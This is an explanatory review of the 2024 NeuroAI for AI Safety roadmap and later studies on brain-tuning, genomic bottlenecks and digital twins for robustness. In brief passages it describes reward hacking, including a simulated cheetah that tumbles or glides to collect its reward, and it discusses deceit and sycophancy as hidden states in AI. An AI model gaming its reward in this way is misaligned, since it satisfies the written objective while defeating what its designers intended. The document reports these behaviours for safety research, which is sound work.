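# NeuroAI for AI safety: using neuroscience and brain data to align AI

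## What did the 2024 NeuroAI roadmap propose?

NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to study or improve artificial intelligence (AI), and vice versa. The field has official backing in the United States, where a government brain-research programme held a two-day NeuroAI workshop that drew nearly 2,000 people, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*. Much of the work has aimed to make AI more capable. A smaller group of neuroscientists and funders wants to use it for AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, including future systems that act on their own and pursue goals nobody intended.

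Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues make the fullest case for using neuroscience to make AI safer in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap of about a hundred pages. They argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people also cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without too much damage, understand what others mean and cooperate. These abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so researchers might be able to find the features responsible and transfer them to AI. Humans show that general intelligence and cooperation can go together, but most of the roadmap's difficulties arise because it is unclear whether anyone can separate the cooperative part from the rest of the brain.

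The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy for neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap in November 2024. Its founder, James Fickel, made a fortune in the cryptocurrency Ethereum and committed $200 million to brain and longevity research, according to Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024). Patrick Mineault, the lead author, works at the foundation, and most of his coauthors work at universities and research institutes. They wrote the roadmap for neuroscientists who might take up AI safety and for AI safety funders who might pay them. An employee of the funder led the writing of a document that ends by asking for large investments in neurotechnology, which is a reason to read its feasibility estimates with some care. The authors are fairly frank, though, in describing many of the proposals as embryonic and tracing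 them to white papers, blog posts and short talks.

### Brain data and other basic terms

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through slow changes in blood oxygen. It covers the whole brain but blurs fast events together. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of large groups of neurons. It tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly. Electrodes implanted in the brain or on its surface can record small groups of neurons and sometimes single ones, but they require surgery.

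A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that lets a computer read signals from the brain or send signals to it. In the BCI results that Mineault and colleagues collected, implanted electrodes decoded speech at up to 13 bits per second, fMRI decoded text at about 7, and one EEG speller reached 1.3. An EEG method that uses visual stimulation reached nearly 17, but they consider that signal less relevant to training AI. They also warn that the tasks differ too much for a fair ranking.

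A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, whereas the other methods record neural activity.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A loss function is the score that training is meant to reduce, so it defines what counts as success. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

### Safety goals and levels of study

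Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by three goals, which they take from a framework that DeepMind researchers published in 2018.

Robustness means that a system behaves safely when it meets unexpected inputs. The roadmap's example is a photograph of a chihuahua, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that an image classifier confidently labels a microwave. Specification means defining what the system should do so that it does what people mean. Reward hacking is a specification failure, which *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop page from the major AI conference ICLR, attributes to a gap between the reward that designers wrote down and the one they intended. Assurance means that people can monitor, understand and control the system, for example by using an interpretability tool to inspect a model's internal workings.

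The proposals also differ in how closely they would copy the brain. The authors describe this difference using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished, which can be illustrated with a cash register. The computational level describes the problem the machine solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes the symbols it uses for numbers and the order in which it adds and carries digits. The implementation level describes the physical parts that do the work, such as gears or transistors. A researcher could likewise study the brain's goals, its representations and procedures, or its cells and synapses.

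The authors' summary of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong lists seven proposals. The April 2025 revision added an eighth, an "evolutionary curriculum" by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Marr's level | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Train models to reproduce the responses of sensory brain areas, then copy what makes those areas robust | Algorithmic | Robustness |
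| Embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain and body, using recordings and behaviour | Algorithmic and implementation | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its connectome and neural activity | Implementation | Simulation |
| Cognitive architectures | Build a broad, runnable model of human thinking | Computational | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Train AI models to represent things more as brains do | Algorithmic | Specification, robustness |
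| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages that follow the history of animal evolution | Computational | Specification |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what the brain learns to optimise | Computational | Specification |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply the tools of brain research to AI models | None given | Assurance |

The 2024 NeuroAI roadmap uses "simulation" for proposals that would reproduce a whole mind with all its safety-relevant properties. These proposals would therefore be relevant to all three goals.

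### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs and decides what to do, written precisely enough to run on a computer. Experts have mostly built these by hand, each to explain a few findings from psychology. The roadmap proposes building a much broader one from probabilistic programs, which are programs that contain random choices. Researchers can run such a program forward to generate behaviour or backward to explain it. For example, if a program describes how a hungry person picks a door given a belief about where the food is, running it forward predicts the choice, and running it backward from an observed choice gives the probability of each possible belief.

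The plan is to train several large models on human behaviour in many tasks. A behavioural model would predict what people do. A cognitive model would generate a probabilistic program that explains why they do it. An inference model would quickly compute what that program implies, making good use of limited computing power, as people must.

Part of the case for safety rests on inductive biases, the built-in expectations that guide learning when data are scarce. For example, humans expect objects to go on existing when out of sight, and Mineault and colleagues think such expectations help people explore safely. The other part rests on modular design, which lets engineers check perception, memory and decision-making separately if each has its own module with a clear interface.

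So far, researchers have built prototypes that match human performance on isolated tasks. One team trained models on a large body of human decisions about risk, and another fine-tuned a language model on data from 160 psychology tasks. The resulting models could predict and simulate what people do across a broad set of tasks. The roadmap still calls the existing data insufficient. A model that accurately predicts human decisions about risk will also reproduce the bad ones, and none of these studies tested whether an AI with such an architecture would behave more safely.

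The recent history of AI also counts against the idea. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts that by about 2020 many researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with massive computing power and data had beaten hand-crafted designs, including brain-inspired ones. The roadmap partly answers this objection by proposing that models learn the inductive biases from human data instead of having people write them by hand. But this makes the system's safety harder to assure. The roadmap would let probabilistic programs call large language models as modules, and the networks inside those modules are opaque to engineers. The more the system relies on these networks, the less the clear interfaces between modules help engineers verify it.

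### The evolutionary curriculum

Zador's proposal begins with what he calls "alien errors", mistakes that no human or animal would make. For example, an image classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to rely on the background. Engineers can fix each error, but others will keep appearing. Animals' visual systems evolved to pick out predators, prey and mates against changing backgrounds, and Zador expects AI to make mistakes more familiar to us if it acquires its abilities in an order similar to the one in which animals evolved them. Agents would start with movement and basic senses, go on to chasing and escaping, and later learn to cooperate and use tools. He calls the result he hopes for "AI domestication". Dogs could learn to read human social cues because they already shared much of their neural machinery with people, and AI systems with a similar developmental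 history might be easier to align for the same reason.

A toy search problem shows why stages could help. If reaching the right solution takes *N* successive left-or-right choices, with no feedback until the end, a searcher may have to try 2^*N* paths. With 20 choices, that is 1,048,576 paths. Four waypoints along the correct path would divide it into five segments of four choices each. Each segment has only 2^4 = 16 paths, and the searcher can finish one segment before starting the next, so the total is at most 5 × 16 = 80. In general, *k* equal segments reduce the maximum number of paths from 2^*N* to *k* × 2^(*N*/*k*).

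The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that somebody knows where the waypoints are and that the searcher can recognise each one on arrival. Evolutionary history suggests candidate waypoints for robust vision and movement. It is a weaker guide to cooperation with humans, since crocodiles share many early ancestors with dogs but don't cooperate with humans as dogs do.

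The proposal's other component is a "genomic bottleneck". The human genome holds roughly a gigabyte of information, while a full list of the brain's connections might take 10^15 bits, more than a hundred thousand times as much. A complete wiring diagram would not fit in the genome, so the genome must carry rules for wiring a brain. Zador would pass each generation of AI through a similar bottleneck, hoping to preserve general solutions and filter out quirks. He would use gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by small corrections, instead of the random mutation of natural evolution.

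This component has experimental support. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a study that Zador co-authored, used a small "genomic" network to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. They looked for a genome *G* that minimises

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*),

where *E*₀ is the larger network's error before it has any training of its own, *H* is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets the trade-off between them. In practice they fixed the genome's size and alternated two steps: train the large network briefly, then train the small one to approximate its connections and restart the large network from that approximation.

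A genome 322 times smaller than the network it encoded gave 94% accuracy on handwritten digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. The gains did not always carry over to new material. A network that started from the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. In a harder test that moved from photographs of objects to house numbers, however, the compressed early layers reached 50% accuracy about one and a half times as fast as layers copied without compression.

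The result most relevant to safety came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. With ordinary training, the cheetah usually found odd solutions, such as tumbling or gliding on its back. With networks that started from a compressed genome, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues took this as a sign that compression discourages reward hacking. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated body and a mild compression of about five times. Compression should also remove only tricks that take more information to encode than the intended behaviour does, so a simple way of cheating could survive.

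None of these experiments tested the curriculum. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) does combine a sequence of tasks with a genomic bottleneck, adding new modules to a network as the tasks progress. With direct training, connections in the modules for the most recent tasks were much harder to compress, while the genome-generated connections kept a simple structure throughout. This suggests that the two components can work together, but the result measures compressibility, not alien errors or cooperation.

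Zador's proposal is also in tension with the roadmap's stated preference for methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Mineault made a similar commitment in *NeuroAI for AI safety*, a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, where he linked the field to "d/acc", a programme that favours defensive technologies. But the benefits Zador promises include more efficient learning and flexible autonomous behaviour, which would make AI more capable whether or not the domestication worked.

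### Are humans safe to copy?

Mineault and colleagues propose copying the human brain selectively. Researchers would take the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), and avoid the known flaws. They concede that the brain is a strange model for safe AI, because people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and a naive copy would reproduce these weaknesses along with human strengths. They add that choosing an admirable person such as Gandhi as the template would not solve this. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy that received different inputs might not behave like the original.

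Selective copying requires knowing which properties to copy, and the authors write elsewhere in the roadmap that it is "very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain are truly critical". They respond by recommending work at all of Marr's levels, so that each adds constraints. But more constraints from the brain make selective copying harder, because a more faithful copy is more likely to include the tribalism. A looser copy leaves out more of the flaws but may also lose whatever made the good properties work.

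For perception, the reply still mostly holds. Researchers can state the property they want, try to build it in, and test whether the system withstands attacks. If they copied the wrong feature, the test will probably show it. Cooperation is harder, because an agent that understands other people's beliefs can use that understanding to help or deceive them, and humans do both. Copying the ability does not copy a motive to use it well. A detailed simulation of a whole brain involves hardly any selection of what to copy. The authors hope that interpretability tools might one day help people understand and steer such a model, but they call this speculative.

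Even researchers who start from the brain do not assume that an AI resembling it will be safe. Steven Byrnes, whose work the roadmap calls prescient, studies the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that has a human-like range of abilities and learns broadly as a brain does. The announcement of his revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, presents such systems as a distinct and unsolved alignment problem, centred on the design of their reward functions.

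*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, proposes a lower standard for alignment. It argues that people should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. By that standard, ordinary human failings are only a weak objection to copying the brain. But people can tolerate one another's lapses partly because a single person can usually do only limited damage and others can step in. Neither condition is certain to hold for an AI more capable than its overseers.

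## Does fine-tuning on brain data make AI models safer?

Developers mostly train AI on what people write, choose or do. A model can learn to reproduce those outputs through a shortcut that fails when circumstances change. Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings could make such shortcuts harder to learn, because a recording carries traces of how a person reached a decision as well as the decision. Process supervision means training a model on the steps toward an answer as well as the answer. It has improved the mathematical reasoning of language models, but people have to write or check the steps, which is slow and expensive. In "brain-informed process supervision", brain recordings would replace the written steps.

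According to the roadmap, brain data should help most where people cannot easily explain themselves, as with moral judgments, social intuitions or a driver's reflexes. It might also help where a hidden state itself matters, such as malice or sycophancy that does not show in behaviour. The roadmap outlines three designs. The first would match a model's internal activity to the brain activity of a person who sees or hears the same thing. The second would have a language model generate hidden "brain tokens" before it answers, much as reasoning models generate intermediate steps. The third would guide a search program, such as one that plays Go, toward options that a human player appears to have considered, based on their brain activity. The experiments below all use versions of the first design.

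### How brain-tuning works

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, gave the method its name. (The roadmap dates their paper to 2004, which is a misprint.) They used public fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from a radio show, about 6.4 hours in all. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model receives the same audio as the person, cut into overlapping 16-second windows.
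2. The model turns each window into a series of internal activation vectors, *o*₁ to *o*_*N*, and a pooling step averages them into one.
3. Blood flow responds several seconds late, and the scanner takes only one image every two seconds. The researchers therefore thin out the model's activations to the scanner's pace and link each image to the preceding ten seconds.
4. A linear map *W* turns the pooled activations into a predicted value for each voxel, the small block of brain tissue that is the scanner's unit of measurement.
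5. The training program compares the prediction with the real scan and adjusts both *W* and the model's own weights to shrink the error.

Leaving out the delay, the prediction is *ŷ* = *W* · (1/*N*) Σ *o*_*i*, and training minimises the squared error ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖², where *y* is the recorded scan.

Step 5 distinguishes brain-tuning from measuring a brain score. To measure the score, researchers leave the model's weights unchanged, fit only a linear map, and correlate its predictions with scans from a story they held back. They usually divide the correlation by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of how much of the signal any model could predict.

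### Stories and speech models

Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech model, Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. In the brain regions that process meaning, the brain score rose by about 30% for the first two and did not change significantly for Whisper. After tuning, the score depended less on low-level features such as individual speech sounds in all three families. The tuned models also did better on most speech tasks, including transcription and identifying words, but only one family improved at recognising emotion in a voice. That improvement was slight, and the other two families got slightly worse.

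The controls are fairly convincing evidence that the matching brain data contributed to these results. Models tuned on scans that no longer matched the audio generally did worse than the originals, and further training on the audio alone changed little. But speech models also improved when the researchers tuned them on the internal activations of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. These gains were on the same two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, which suggests that much of what the scans supplied was information about meaning that text models already have.

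*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), a follow-up, strengthens that suspicion. It trained each model on three people's scans together, using about 16 hours of stories per person. To predict a new person's brain activity, the tuned models needed about a fifth as much data as the originals, and with all the data their brain scores were up to 50% higher. That is an advance for neuroscientists who want to model many people's brains. On the study's two language tasks, though, the gains grew with more scans only until they matched those of a speech model tuned on Llama 2. Anyone who mainly wants a better speech model could therefore use Llama 2 instead of collecting brain scans.

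### Scans of moral judgment

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, ran the test closest to AI safety. They fine-tuned four BERT-type text models, with 108 to 864 million parameters, on brain scans, on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments called ETHICS, or on both. The scans came from people who read about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how wrong each one was.

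Neither the brain score nor accuracy on ETHICS improved reliably. The largest model's brain score was 0.271 before tuning and 0.273 after training on both sources, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.1. On the harder ETHICS questions, one model averaged 66.1% with the scans and 65.7% without them. The largest averaged 51.8% with them and 59.5% without, though these averages come from only nine and three training runs.

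This is weaker evidence against the idea than it may look. The brain scores did not rise, so the training never produced the more brain-like moral representations whose effects the researchers wanted to study. Mineault and colleagues suggest there was too little data, and Karpov and colleagues also call for more. A positive result would also have had limits, since a model could correctly identify which acts people condemn and still do harm.

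### Sitcoms, bilingual readers and deliberate misalignment

Later researchers have tried narrower brain regions and new kinds of recording. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) used scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends* to tune a small audio-video model. They trained it to predict activity in only the superior temporal sulcus, a region that responds to social interaction. The first three seasons provided about 28 hours of training data per person, but the researchers still had to relax their usual standard for reliable voxels because it would have left some participants with none.

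The tuned models had higher brain scores in the target region and were better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even after the researchers removed every clip from *Friends*. They were no better at judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Understanding what people mean is part of the specification problem, so the sarcasm result is somewhat relevant to safety. But the models improved only on material similar to their training data, whereas the hope behind the roadmap is that brain data will help models cope with unfamiliar situations.

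*Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scans of bilingual readers could improve a model in more than one language. After tuning, models built for a single language beat their original versions on seven of nine English tests and six of seven Chinese ones. Bilingual data also gave better results than monolingual data on most of the seven models or tests used to compare them. But the individual gains look small. In an earlier version with six participants, *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models* (Negi, Oota and Deniz, 2025), an English model improved on nine of ten tests, but by less than one point on six of them. The Chinese model's six successes out of seven included two ties.

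Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, turned the method around and made models less brain-like. Their set-up has one component that learns to predict the scan from the model's activations. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the rest of the model, so the activations gradually lose whatever the predictor was using. Meanwhile a second objective preserves the model's ability to predict words. The total loss is

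*L* = 0.1 *L*_language + 10 *L*_brain.

The researchers used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or radio stories. For comparison, they put other copies of the models through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order.

Across more than 200 language datasets, the brain-misaligned models did worse than the comparison models more often than they did better. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weak or inconsistent for GPT-2. Models fine-tuned toward the brain did better than the comparison models in every setting, although the original models, without fine-tuning, did best in some.

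Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their results also fit a more modest reading. Grammar and meaning help predict activity in the brain's language regions, so removing whatever predicts this activity will probably remove some grammar and meaning too. Merlin and Toneva cite the roadmap for the idea that brain-aligned models may be safer, but they tested only language.

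### Brain-guided reasoning

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to use brain data as process supervision. The study used brain scans of ten people solving 70 logic problems with made-up words, as in "All blons are pink". It tested ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, far larger than those in the earlier studies. The people averaged 86.4% on the problems, and the models scored from 71.4% to 97.1%.

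The researchers first fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the scans. When the model got a problem wrong and the person got it right, they shifted the activations in a direction that made the mapped activity more like the person's. They could correct every wrong answer in the six models they tested this way, but this is less impressive because the program checked the answer every few steps and stopped as soon as it was correct. Random data in place of the scans had the same advantage and did significantly worse. The researchers also tried an average of the successful directions on new problems, which is a better test, and it helped four of the six models.

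They also added the brain scans to fine-tuning, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points (range 0.5 to 6.4) over fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. The largest gain came on a type of logic problem that the scans did not cover, where one model's best run rose from 70.5% to 83.7%. This is the best evidence so far that adding brain data to behavioural labels can help, and unlike the sarcasm result, the gain carried over to a somewhat different task.

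The method cannot yet supervise a thought process. Most people answered within one to three seconds, about the time fMRI needs for a single image, so the researchers had to use one combined pattern per problem and could not follow the steps of reasoning. They suggest that EEG, or its magnetic counterpart MEG, might do better. The method also depended on knowing which people had solved each problem. Logic problems have correct answers, but for moral judgment someone would have to decide whose brain activity the model should copy.

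| Study | Brain score | Capability | Relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | Up about 30% in two of three model families | Better on most speech tasks | Not tested |
| Karpov and colleagues | No significant change | Not tested separately | No reliable gain on moral questions |
| Moussa and Toneva | Up by as much as 50% | Matched tuning on Llama 2 | Not tested |
| Policzer and colleagues | Up in the target region | Better at sarcasm, not emotion | Indirect at most |
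| Negi and colleagues | Up in most voxels that respond to meaning | Mostly small gains in two languages | Not tested |
| Merlin and Toneva | Deliberately lowered | Worse on language tasks overall | Not tested |
| Xiao and colleagues | Not the aim | Up 2.2 points over answers alone | Not tested |

The roadmap, written before most of this work, identified no clear demonstration that brain-tuning had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. The later studies in the table did not measure honesty, willingness to cause harm or resistance to manipulation, so they do not change that assessment.

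### Why a higher brain score is weak evidence of safety

Brain scores may be a poor substitute for the missing safety tests. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and compared each model's match to the brain's language network with its abilities. The match tracked knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than reasoning or knowledge of the world, so a high score on this measure may mostly mean that a model has good grammar.

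Scores for particular brain regions are more informative, because an overall score could miss a change in a region that matters for safety. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made specialist versions of three language models for six domains, including social and numerical thinking. They used instructions or fine-tuning on text, with no brain data in training. The specialists tended to predict activity best in the matching brain regions, while the overall brain score barely changed. But if an instruction to focus on social matters is enough to make a model more like the brain's social regions, that similarity is weak evidence of how the model will treat people.

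### When would brain data be worth collecting?

Mineault and colleagues say brain data could be preferable to behavioural data when behaviour cannot reveal the information, or when brain data provide more information per dollar.

The second condition is hard to meet. The roadmap gives a rate of 6.95 bits per second for decoding text from fMRI, and about 39 for ordinary speech. One hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, so:

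- fMRI: 360,000 × 6.95 ≈ 2.5 million bits
- speech: 360,000 × 39 ≈ 14 million bits

fMRI yields 6.95 bits per second and speech yields 39, so fMRI would be cheaper per bit only if an hour of scanning cost less than about 18% as much as an hour of recorded speech. Recording speech takes a microphone, whereas fMRI needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet. The best implanted electrodes would yield about 4.8 million bits in an hour. Many kinds of visible behaviour have a lower estimated ceiling than speech, at 10 bits per second. Implanted electrodes exceed that rate, and fMRI comes within a factor of two of it, but fMRI still costs more to collect than behaviour.

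These rates are only a rough proxy for training value. A decoding experiment measures how well a computer can recover something the researchers already know, such as the text a person heard. Those bits are useless for training a model that can read the text. A recording's training value depends on how much it adds to the text and the person's answer. That could be very little, or quite a lot if the recording revealed an unspoken doubt. The gain Xiao and colleagues found over correct answers alone is a more direct measure, although they did not compare costs.

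Behavioural data can also reveal more than a person's final answer. Researchers can show people three images, ask which two are most alike, and use the answers to change how a vision model represents images. In one study that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers used such judgments to train a "teacher" model, which then produced a much larger set of humanlike judgments for fine-tuning other models. Those models learned better from few examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. In another study, people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it. Models trained to attend to those parts relied less on brittle details and resisted some adversarial attacks. Both studies improved robustness, one of the roadmap's own safety goals, using data collected without brain scanners.

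The better argument for brain data is that it may contain information that behaviour cannot reveal, such as a hidden motive or an intuition the person cannot describe. But fine-tuning a model on brain recordings of people following stories teaches it whatever best predicts the recordings, which is mostly language. To capture deceit, researchers would need recordings labelled to show when people are being deceitful, and those labels would usually come from the instructions people were given or from their behaviour. The brain data would then have to add something beyond the labels, such as a pattern that still identifies deceit in new situations where behaviour gives no clue.

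The roadmap recommends recording people for ten hours or more each while they play games that involve cooperation, bargaining or betrayal, such as Diplomacy. According to the roadmap, there was no known attempt to fine-tune a model on brain recordings from games. A useful trial would train one model on the players' moves and explanations, train another on the same data plus the brain recordings, and compare how honestly the two behave in a game that neither was trained on. If the recordings helped, researchers would still need to check whether spending the same money on more players and better questions would have helped as much.

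## Can the brain's perception and motives be copied into AI?

Brain-tuning can work without anyone knowing what the model has learned from the recordings. A more ambitious plan is to find out how part of the brain works and build the same mechanism into AI. Researchers have made the most progress on vision, because people have little trouble with images that fool computers. A smaller group hopes to do the same for the drives that make people care about one another.

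### Sensory digital twins

A sensory digital twin is a neural network that predicts how neurons in a sensory area will respond to an input. To build one for vision, researchers show an animal thousands of photographs while they record from thousands of neurons. They then train a network with two parts. A shared "core" turns each image into a set of numerical features, and each neuron has its own "readout", a set of weights that combines those features into a predicted firing rate. If the core turns image *x* into features *f*(*x*), the prediction for neuron *i* is roughly

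*r*_*i* = *w*_*i* · *f*(*x*).

Training adjusts both the core *f* and the weights *w*_*i* to match the recordings. The core is the valuable part because all the neurons share it, so it has to capture the processing they have in common. Researchers can also experiment on it as often as they like without using an animal.

Mineault and colleagues estimated how much recording this would take. They collected results from ten studies of visual areas in mice and macaques and found that accuracy followed a regular curve:

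FEVE = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*).

Here *t* is recording time, *a* and *c* are fitted constants, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. FEVE, the "fraction of explainable variance explained", is the share of the variation in a neuron's response, excluding random noise, that the twin predicts. Under this formula, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance grows as a power of recording time. That ratio is 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so the last few percentage points take much more recording time.

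Extending the curves to 80% gave about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 8 hours for mouse V1, and 26 hours for macaque V4 (an area further along the visual pathway). A single session with current probes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours, so V4 would need implants that stay in place, or several days of recording with a method that can follow the same neurons.

These are best-case figures. The studies used different images and processing, all but one used still pictures, and the test images resembled the training images. This last limitation matters most for safety, because a twin could reach 80% on ordinary photographs and still respond to an adversarial image very differently from a brain.

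The core is also harder to learn than the readouts. In the roadmap's simulations, a core that lacked the right features limited the twin's accuracy no matter how long the recording was. In mouse data, cores improved much more slowly than readouts as the data grew. Researchers can, however, pool neurons from many animals to train a core. One team trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With it, they needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. The roadmap tentatively concludes that with such cores, sessions of two or three hours should be enough for good models of individual visual neurons in mice and macaques.

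It is less clear how to build a digital twin of the human visual cortex. Researchers rarely record single neurons there, and one fMRI voxel averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so very different models fit the scans about equally well. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a twin on macaque data and then fine-tuning it on human data.

### Does the brain's robustness carry over?

The usual test is an adversarial attack, like the one on the chihuahua photograph. The attacker makes whatever change most increases the model's error, within a small fixed limit. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data. It takes a lot of computing, and the resulting models are still less robust than people. The roadmap cites a prediction that human-level robustness on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would take orders of magnitude more computing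 than GPT-4 did. Adding more ordinary data also brings diminishing gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that robustness improves only logarithmically as the training set grows.

The roadmap reports no known attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then test it against adversarial attacks. The studies it cites mostly used neural data as an extra objective for networks learning to classify images. In one, matching the activity of 188 neurons in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the end of the pathway for recognising objects, improved accuracy under a weak attack by about 21%. The largest gain, 37%, came from a network with a front end that imitated V1.

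The 37% may be an overestimate. Many attacks follow a network's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the error. A component that hides the gradient can block these attacks without making the network robust. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried a stronger set of attacks and had to drop all seven models with the V1-like front end because the attacks could not run on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust these models were.

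Better-controlled evidence comes from neural guidance, in which researchers trained image classifiers so that a late layer also matched fMRI responses from one of seven areas along the human visual pathway. Guidance from later areas made the classifiers harder to fool than guidance from V1. The guided models also beat controls trained to match random noise or scans of the wrong images, so the benefit depended on the brain's response to each image.

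Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether guided models are harder to fool because they rely less on fine texture and more on coarse or medium-scale detail, as people do. Across the models, reliance on the medium band that people use to recognise objects correlated at 0.98 with robustness. But when the researchers trained new models to rely on that band, by scrambling all other detail in 30% or 50% of the training images, the models became easier to fool. Training toward coarse detail helped only modestly. Shao and colleagues now suspect that the benefit comes from how the brain arranges categories of object relative to one another, but which features of that arrangement matter is still unknown.

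Copying a mechanism from the brain can make an AI worse even when the evidence seems to support it. An engineer who saw a correlation of 0.98 would have had good reason to copy the preference for medium-scale detail, but doing so would have harmed the AI's performance.

Similarity to the brain is also a poor guide to robustness in general. Across 118 vision models, Hoak and colleagues found that average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Some individual tests predicted this accuracy better, especially those that measure whether a model relies on an object's shape or its texture. Making a model robust also doesn't reliably make it more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to V4 and IT than ordinary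 ones, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar point about how models categorize objects.

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) extends the idea from image recognition to models that handle both images and text. It finds that models more similar to early visual cortex tend to be more resistant to sycophantic manipulation. This is closer to AI safety, but early visual areas mostly process simple features such as edges, and it is hard to see why matching them would help a model resist pressure from a user. Some other difference between the models might explain the link.

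Even where brain data helps, adversarial training may help more, and most of the studies in the roadmap compared brain data only with ordinary training. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a robust network stood in for the brain. They trained "student" networks on a small artificial dataset and attacked them. With the least training data, students that learned only from labels scored 45%, those that also matched the robust network's internal activity scored 62%, and those with adversarial training scored 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone, and about twice as much computing could produce the same gain.

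Data from real brains would probably work less well than data from this stand-in, whose activity the researchers could measure completely. In a second simulation with small photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the measurements. A digital twin might help by filtering noise out of neural recordings. Mineault and colleagues still describe the direct path from neural data to robustness as "rather narrow", and put more hope in understanding how the brain achieves robustness.

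### Getting the mechanism out of the twin

A twin is itself a neural network and, like the brain area it models, is opaque. But it is easier to study, because researchers can inspect every connection, switch parts off and repeat an experiment exactly. The plan is to use interpretability tools to find what makes the twin robust, then build that into other AI systems.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) modelled IT neurons by fitting a linear map from one layer of an adversarially trained image classifier to the recordings. This is a sensible way to predict neurons, but much of the robustness in a twin with such a core would come from the adversarial training, so extracting it might teach engineers little that they did not already know.

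Several interpretability methods come from neuroscience. Neuroscientists chart how a neuron's response changes as they rotate a line or bend a curve, and AI researchers have done the same with artificial neurons. In one image classifier, they found a family of units that each preferred curves at a particular angle. They charted the units' responses, then wrote a small circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. The plan for digital twins requires something similar.

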